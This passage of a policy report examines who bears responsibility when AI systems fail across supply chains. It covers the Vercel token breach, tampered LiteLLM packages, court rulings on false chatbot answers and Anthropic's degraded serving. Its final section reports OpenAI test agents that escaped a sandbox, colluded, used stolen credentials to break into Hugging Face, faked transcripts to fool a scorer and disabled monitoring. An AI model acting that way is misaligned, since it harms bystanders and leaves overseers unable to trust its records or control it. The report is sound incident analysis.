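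*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users don't learn about risks further up the chain. Suppliers may keep the knowledge to themselves, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their technologies interact. The last reason fits this case well, because the attacker needed three weaknesses together to reach customers' keys by this route: a token with broad permissions, a permissive Workspace setting and readable secrets.

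The concept has to be broadened somewhat to cover Vercel, though. Cobbe and colleagues had in mind chains of companies that together produce an AI system's output. Context.ai contributed nothing to Vercel's hosting service, so it would not have appeared on a list of Vercel's suppliers.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest extending the horizon by tracking data between companies and by requiring providers to know their customers, though they expect the second measure to reveal only a step or two. Audits could probably have helped in this case, because restricting which apps staff can connect is a known control. An auditor can check for it on customers' behalf, just as auditors inspect datacentres.

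### How much of this is peculiar to AI

Arcade, which works on agent security, blames the breach on a decades-old pattern in which an outside app stores many people's long-lived tokens and so becomes a valuable target. The company says the breach involved no prompt injection, model bug or flaw in MCP.

The pattern predates AI assistants. In April 2022 GitHub, which stores source code for developers, disclosed that an attacker had used stolen OAuth tokens to download private code from dozens of organisations. GitHub had issued the tokens to Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which tests code automatically. In 2025 attackers stole tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a chat product for sales teams, and used them to enter hundreds of customers' systems. SecurityBrief UK quotes a security executive who says the Vercel breach worked the same way.

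AI may still make the pattern more dangerous, because an assistant has more reason to ask for broad access. A code-testing service needs code, while an office assistant could need any email or document, depending on what the user asks. Context.ai's suite let agents act in users' other applications, and the reports of "Allow All" and of full access to Google Drive suggest that the company asked for broad access. But this is evidence about one company, and none of these accounts compares AI apps with other apps to show whether they generally receive broader permissions. Broad access is also partly a design choice, since Google offers a permission limited to files that the user selects.

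System prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model, create a visibility problem that is specific to AI. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several organisations in a chain can each add instructions, and that each sees only its own. If a furniture shop's assistant refuses a valid refund, the shop may be unable to tell whether its own instructions or someone else's caused the refusal. At Vercel, by contrast, the missing information was a list of connected apps, which an administrator could look up.

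### The altered LiteLLM package

Four weeks before Vercel's disclosure, attackers reached users of LiteLLM, the gateway to different models that also had an MCP flaw, by tampering with the software. On 24 March 2026, they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages from which developers install LiteLLM.

Dholakia and Jaffer of LiteLLM believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's automated build process. According to GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), Trivy exposed an access token before the uploads.

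Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway, according to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. Version 1.82.8 also added a type of file that Python can run at startup, so the malware could run even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM. It collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run applications together. A gateway is an attractive target because it may hold an organisation's keys to several model providers.

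Sources agree that the first upload came at 10:39 UTC but disagree about how long the versions were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say that PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after the upload, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives 13:38, almost three hours after it. LiteLLM repeated the shorter figure in a later update and said that the packages were gone by 16:00. A company checking whether it installed one should allow for the longer period.

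Anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM with Python's standard installer during that period may have been affected. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe because its build uses a fixed version of each package. None of these sources includes a count of victims. LiteLLM found no signs of compromise in its last 20 versions, and an outside firm reviewed the result.

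LiteLLM's users could check whether they were exposed by looking up a version number. Vercel's customers could identify their unmarked secrets, but they depended on Vercel to tell them whether the attacker had read any. So the LiteLLM case meets the cloud's condition about records much better. But LiteLLM's users were no more likely to know about Trivy's place in its build process than Vercel's customers were to know about Context.ai.

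### What graphs of AI suppliers show

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models a supply chain as a graph. Each point is a component, such as a model or dataset, and each arrow leads to a component built from it. A developer's horizon is the number of steps upstream they can see, and any interactions beyond it are hidden from them.

For example, a developer might adapt a model they bought using a new dataset, without knowing that the dataset overlaps with the model's original training data. The finished model may then be overconfident about cases like those in the overlap, and the developer wouldn't know to check for this.

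The team also proves a result about explanations. Suppose that a hiring tool relies on a chain of models from different companies, and the employer has to explain why it rejected an applicant. The employer can't examine the upstream models directly, so it combines the suppliers' explanations with its own, and each contains some error. If the first supplier's expected squared error is e and the chain has d models, the expected squared error at the end is at most

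C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2)).

C and K depend on how strongly each model responds to its inputs and how noisy the explanations are. If C is 2 and there are five models, the first error can grow 16-fold, and later errors can add 15K. If C is one half, the first error shrinks to a sixteenth of its size and later errors add less than 2K, however long the chain. The exponential growth the team emphasises therefore requires C to exceed 1.

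In simulations, the combined explanations generally got worse as the chain became longer or wider. Applicants who followed them would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The simulations used small networks trained on artificial data, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the errors are in commercial products. An approximate explanation of a model's behaviour can lose a lot of accuracy when one supplier passes it to another, but a simple message such as "this key has leaked" loses little.

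Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to find out who depends on whom. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched Google for news of deals and partnerships in each month since November 2022, then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After merging duplicate names and dropping rare or unclear entries, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Google had the most established links, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

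| Links between companies | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The last column shows how many companies with equal shares of the links would produce the same concentration. For models, 1,204 companies appear in the data, but the links are as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares. A fault at one of the best-connected suppliers could therefore affect a large part of the industry.

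The figures count reported relationships regardless of spending or use, so a small trial can count as much as a huge contract. Starting with 36 model providers also makes those companies look more central. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they also treat the figure of 27.6 as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36. A search built around 36 names could produce such a figure even if it missed much of the market.

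They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had unavailable sources and one had the wrong status. The check suggests that most recorded links are real, but it can't show how many are missing. Companies announce partnerships and investments, but they rarely announce that an employee has connected an app to a work account. A map made from public documents would therefore be unlikely to show a link like the one between Vercel and Context.ai until that link had caused a breach.

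## Hallucination and model change: Air Canada's chatbot and Anthropic's degraded responses

The PocketOS incident involved no attacker, and some AI failures don't involve a destructive command either. A chatbot may tell a customer something false, or a model that worked well last month may start giving worse answers. Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for false statements. Two of the most detailed accounts of worsening answers come from Anthropic, whose changes caused the problem.

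### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. According to its chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims made after the trip.

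Moffatt paid full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. These facts come from the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

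The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. On negligence, he noted that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

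Rivers awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had claimed $880, but that figure left taxes and airport charges out of the reduced fares. The damages should probably have been $670.88, because Rivers's itemised figures contain two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

### What the tribunal left open

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, when many company chatbots still chose from answers that staff had written in advance. The false statement may have been an editing mistake rather than a hallucination. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers's reasoning applies equally to scripted and generative chatbots.

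The tribunal also didn't consider whether a supplier had provided the chatbot, or whether Air Canada could recover the money from that supplier. It didn't decide whether the airline's contract terms would have protected it, because Air Canada relied on those terms without producing them. The law lecturer Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

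### Later decisions on false statements

A higher court has since ruled on a chatbot that invented its answers. Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's managing directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes. When asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not recognised titles. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the company had never claimed on its website that they had.

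Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify over a chatbot's answer and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer. It also said that a contractor had built and trained the chatbot using only accurate material.

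The judges didn't need to find the technical cause. They held that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot because the company had repaired it so easily. After the complaint, Aesthetify had an instruction added to answer neutrally about specialist titles, and a filter to suppress the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges reasoned that it could have done this before launch, since prospective patients were obviously going to ask about them. The company was also responsible for its contractor's work.

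Aesthetify therefore could not defend itself against an outsider on the grounds that a model's answer is hard to trace to one component. That difficulty makes it hard to divide responsibility among suppliers, so it would matter if Aesthetify tried to recover its costs from the contractor or the model provider.

The Hamm court allowed an appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not yet final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Hamm and Air Canada cases as possible signs that courts are "effectively" holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable however careful they were. That reading goes a little too far, because Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, and the Hamm judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable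 care. The Hamm judges also left open what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions.

Sixteen days after the hearing in Hamm, a Munich court issued an interim order against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a publisher complained that a search for its name and the German word for "scam" produced a summary accusing it of subscription traps. Google's search box had suggested the second word. The summary mixed the publisher up with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. It pointed out that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over something they had never written, so it might have no remedy if Google weren't responsible.

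Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of direct liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary. The ruling has limited authority. It is a preliminary injunction from a regional court, and a surgeon recently lost a separate German case, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management, a trade magazine.

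Both German courts rejected the defence that people know AI makes mistakes. The Hamm judges thought that many consumers trusted a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. The Munich court said AI Overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

A Chinese court was more lenient toward a chatbot's provider. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user a false answer, then generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and an invitation to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the company had taken reasonable care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination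 Errors* adds that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, and that a user must show fault and harm. CTILS dates the decision to December 2025, while the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. The decision is final because neither side appealed.

The outcomes differ partly because the claimants sought different things. The German claimants wanted the statements stopped, and the Munich court said explicitly that an order to stop them didn't depend on fault. The Chinese user wanted damages, and that claim was subject to a test of reasonable care much like the one Air Canada failed.

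In each case, the company sued was the one that had presented the answer to the public. Google and the Hangzhou company ran their own models, so there was no separate deployer for those courts to consider. Air Canada and Aesthetify were deployers, and nobody sued the companies behind their chatbots. The Munich court based its decision partly on the fact that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, which would not be true of a shop that rents a model. But under the Hamm court's reasoning, the shop would still be responsible because it can give the model instructions and filter the output. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision as of June 2026.

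### Ten false answers a day

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives 2,000 answers a day and 0.5% of them are false. That makes

2,000 × 0.005 = 10

false answers a day, or 3,650 a year. The model provider never promised that every answer would be true. The platform provider served every request, and the developer's application gave the model the correct returns policy. A cloud matrix helps to find the party whose component stopped working as specified, but in this case every component works as specified and ten customers a day are still misinformed.

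The model provider could promise an error rate on a published test, but the figure would depend heavily on the test conditions. A model usually makes fewer mistakes when it is given the relevant document than when it answers from its training alone. The error rate also depends on whether the model may decline to answer. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets eight wrong, while another declines 20 and gets four of the remaining 80 wrong. The second model's error rate is lower, at 4% of the questions or 5% of its answers, but 20 people got no answer. The testers also have to decide whether a reply with one false sentence among ten true ones counts as false.

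The shop couldn't learn from any of this how often its own customers get a false answer. The shop, not the provider, knows which statements are true under its returns policy. Its staff can read a sample of answers, but errors this rare are easy to miss. If they read 200 answers, they would find one false answer on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

The shop can better use its knowledge to identify the questions where a mistake would be expensive. An invented 90-day right of return, for example, could cost it the price of a sofa, while a wrong answer about the colour of a chair leg would cost little. For the expensive questions, the developer can have the assistant display wording the shop has approved instead of generating an answer. Air Canada already had the correct wording on its bereavement page.

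This division of labour is fairly clear. The shop picks the questions, the developer builds the mechanism, and the model provider reduces errors everywhere else. Some false answers will still get through, and the decisions so far suggest that the deployer is likely to have to pay for them.

Aesthetify's fix also shows that blocking an error can block true answers. Some of its current or former doctors were specialists, but a chatbot that cannot use the word "specialist" cannot tell patients that.

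### Three faults in serving Claude

A model's error rate can change after a deployer has measured it, even if the deployer does nothing. In August and early September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the infrastructure that runs the models.

A routing system picks a server for each request. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate code chooses one token. Mistakes in the routing or these calculations can make an answer worse even though the model's training hasn't changed.

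| Fault | Effect | Share on Anthropic's own service | Share on partner clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Output corruption, from 25 August | Out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Not published; three models affected | None |
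| Compiler bug, from late August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Not published; one model confirmed, two more suspected | None |

The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. A workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed the bug, which was in a different operation, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on.

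Anthropic's tests missed the faults for several reasons. It ran benchmarks and tried changes on small groups first, but the results were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single mistake in an answer. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they often couldn't look at the bad answers. The symptoms also varied by platform. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't tell their complaints from the usual ones, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

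Customers could see strange characters or poor code, but not which server had handled a request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. A degraded model returns a fluent answer rather than an error that software can detect, such as the one a storage service normally returns when it cannot find a file.

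The split between Anthropic and the partner clouds also makes the platform row of any responsibility table harder to fill in. A company that bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock was a customer of AWS, but the routing fix came from Anthropic and reached Bedrock by 18 September, two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it. That company was also much less exposed to the routing fault than one that bought the same model directly from Anthropic.

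### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published a similar report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about Claude Code and two related products. It again describes three causes, but this time they lay in the software around the model. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers, because the highest setting sometimes made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

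Anthropic's tests again missed the problems. The faulty clearing of old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated experiments kept the company's staff from noticing it. Several weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the instruction to keep messages short. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

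Anthropic deliberately lowered the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Any user could have turned the setting back up, but most didn't, even after Anthropic made it more prominent. As with Vercel's unmarked secrets, this is further evidence that whoever sets a default largely decides what customers use. Anthropic later reset every subscriber's usage limits, which compensated customers, though not in proportion to what each had lost.

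### Three kinds of drift

People call all of these changes "drift", but the causes differ, and so do the parties who can do something about them:

| What changed | Example | Who is best placed to notice | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The shop starts selling mattresses, which have different return rules | The deployer | The deployer or the application developer |
| The model | The model provider replaces one version with another | The model provider knows in advance, and the developer can test | The developer, while the old version is available |
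| The serving system | Anthropic's routing error | The model or platform provider, with help from users' reports | The model or platform provider |

Changed inputs fit the cloud's division of responsibility well. The shop knows it has started selling mattresses, and it can update the documents the assistant reads. Nobody can reverse a change in what customers ask, but the developer can adapt the product to it.

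The changes to Claude Code don't fit neatly in any row. The shorter messages came from a new instruction, which is an input to the model, but Anthropic wrote it and users couldn't remove it. So knowing the type of drift isn't always enough to tell who should fix it. A customer also has to know who controls the part that changed, which in a finished application is usually the developer.

### What pinning and testing can do

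A developer can protect a product from unexpected model changes by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest. The product then keeps the same model until the developer switches, provided that the model provider offers fixed versions and keeps them running.

Before moving to the new version, the developer can run a regression test on both versions, using a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. The furniture shop might supply 300 questions about its returns policy. If the new version gets the 30-day limit wrong, the developer can change the instructions or delay the move.

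Pinning a model version gives the developer time to test the replacement, but only until the retirement date, when the provider stops running the old version. A small firm can reasonably do this testing if the notice period is long, but a short one may force it to choose between an untested model and no product. A company can avoid retirement by running a model with public weights itself, but it then has to maintain the serving system as well.

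Pinning a model version wouldn't have protected customers from Anthropic's 2025 faults. A request for Sonnet 4 still went to Sonnet 4, but sometimes through the wrong server. Regular tests might have caught the problem on Anthropic's own service in the worst hours. They were less likely to catch it on Bedrock, where 0.18% of requests went to the wrong server at the peak. At that rate, if each request was independent, a customer that sent 300 test questions would have had a 58% chance that none of them went to the wrong server.

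Small test sets also can't detect small changes in accuracy. If the shop's false answers doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a test of 300 questions would find three errors on average instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer would have to check about 4,700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than two days of the shop's traffic each time, and a person or another program would have to judge whether each answer was true.

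A deployer or its developer can reasonably take responsibility for checking that a new version handles the most important questions. The provider has to monitor the serving system continuously, because only the provider can see its servers and compare results across all its customers. In 2025 Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### What American banks are expected to check

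Banks have long had to deal with models that get worse over time. For 15 years American regulators set out their expectations in a letter known as SR 11-7, which people still cite in discussions of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

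The excluded guidance covers many of the same difficulties, including that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methods. Under the guidance, the bank should still have its own staff or outsiders validate the vendor's model, and then monitor whether it stays accurate as products, clients and markets change. This makes the deployer responsible for checking a model it cannot fully inspect, which is close to the position of a company that rents a language model.

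One of the main ways banks check a model is by comparing its predictions with what later happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank eventually learns how many did. This check would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because a bank may never find out that its chatbot gave a customer false information unless the customer complains, as Moffatt did to Air Canada.

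Despite the exclusion, the regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for generative AI, and they can act against unsafe practices. But the new guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the regulators have promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

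## AI agents that entered outside organisations' systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the environment they worked in and run the test that went wrong. It therefore didn't have the problem of a bank that rents a language model and has to check something it can't fully inspect. If responsibility for AI failures is hard to divide mainly because so many parties take part, it should be easy to assign in this case.

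OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved in the attack the same day it worked this out, and neither company now disputes their involvement. But California has since sued OpenAI, and much of the argument is about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In this benchmark, which comes from outside developers, each agent attacks a target program and has to bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI explains that it ran the models without the filters that its public products use to block dangerous activity, to see what the models could do without them.

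The agents worked in a sandbox that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, also took part, running with reduced safeguards.

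From 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they entered its production systems, using credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

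METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

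OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the target through the flaw the agents had to use. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

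### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's report describes several earlier incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on Artifactory and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
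| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Responders, who found that agents had administrator access and took the server offline |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI's monitoring, which led staff to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

After the July outage, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the paths they had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

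Hugging Face detected the attack first and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know whose model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies could trace the attack to its source only after comparing their records.

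OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the incident-response leaders didn't know in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

Cobbe and colleagues used the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on what companies can see along a supply chain. A similar limit seems to have existed inside OpenAI, where a team in May and the on-call staff in June each had part of the information. A single company can fix this more easily than the companies in a supply chain can, because it can order its teams to report to one place. OpenAI says it is centralising its incident response.

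After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and found another warning sign. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The training process had sometimes rewarded this probing, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI did not find this until the review, and nobody outside the company could have found it.

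METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they provide little evidence of how OpenAI's staff responded. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Any judgement about whether somebody should have stopped the tests in June therefore still depends largely on OpenAI's account.

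### Records that the agents tried to alter

Capital One and AWS could disagree about blame while relying on the same records. The Hugging Face attack raises the possibility that an agent will tamper with the record of its own actions. The agents researched ways to edit or fake their transcripts to hide their cheating from the scorer. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small-scale.

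OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, so they don't necessarily conflict. In October OpenAI reported a more serious problem, that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

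Human intruders also delete logs, and the usual defence is to keep a copy where the intruder can't reach it. That should work against agents too. But the company running the agent will hold the copy, and outsiders will often have to trust the company's account of what it contains.

### Other companies' weaknesses

Several other parties could have interrupted the attack. ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included impossible tasks, and had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, and removing them would probably have left far fewer agents looking for a way to cheat. It isn't obvious who should have removed them, because an unsolved task may just be very hard, and a test of the most capable models needs hard tasks. But OpenAI at least had the results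 of many attempts.

JFrog could repair Artifactory, but it didn't know about the flaws until OpenAI reported them. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it gave them access to a complicated program that stood between them and the internet. OpenAI could hardly assume that this program had no weaknesses.

The case against Hugging Face is stronger. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processor, one that exposed local files and another that let an outsider run code. A criminal could also have exploited them. Some users had been careless too, and OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a single public dataset. The cloud's division of responsibility easily covers these failures, because it makes Hugging Face responsible for securing its processor and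 users responsible for protecting their credentials.

These faults let OpenAI's agents in, but they didn't cause the agents to attack. After the Capital One breach, the argument over responsibility was between the bank and AWS because neither could control the intruder. OpenAI, however, could control its agents. Hugging Face's flaws might reduce any damages OpenAI owed it, but they don't make OpenAI any less responsible for the attack.

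OpenAI could probably also have prevented the attack most easily. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results. The test was meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards, so the results don't show that OpenAI should have turned every safeguard on. But it could have left a reviewing model running that only alerted staff, which need not have affected the tested models' scores.

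### Evaluators and bystanders

OpenAI ran this test itself, but laboratories also let outside bodies test their models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI controlled the sandbox and also knew how its model had behaved in training and in earlier tests. When an outside evaluator sets up the network, the evaluator controls the sandbox, but the laboratory still has the knowledge of the model's earlier behaviour. The evaluator should make sure that the sandbox is closed, and it is responsible if it leaves a connection open by mistake. But suppose OpenAI had sent its research model to an outside evaluator on 7 July. The evaluator would have needed to know that agents had taken over a package server in the previous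 two weeks, and only OpenAI could have told it. A laboratory that withheld such a warning would be partly to blame for whatever came through the open connection.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR says Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log these incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers in charge. These investigations would help most if the researchers could also examine how staff responded, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

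Some of the organisations affected had nothing to do with AI testing. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. On 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee opened its interim advice to the prime minister by citing an AI agent's unauthorised access to data in Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) quote the committee's letter in *Law at the Speed of AI*. The quoted phrase doesn't name the company that ran the agent, but the two accounts probably refer to the same incident.

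Even a well-drafted shared responsibility model wouldn't help the Australian government here. A bystander hasn't agreed to any division of the work and can't inspect the agent, so it has to rely on its own defences before an intrusion and on the law afterwards.

### *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", whom the state may identify later.

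The complaint makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Blycha and colleagues list the practices that the state alleges:

- creating a public nuisance
- making misleading public statements about how safely OpenAI develops, trains and evaluates its models
- causing or allowing agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission, including with stolen credentials
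- developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safety, security and monitoring measures

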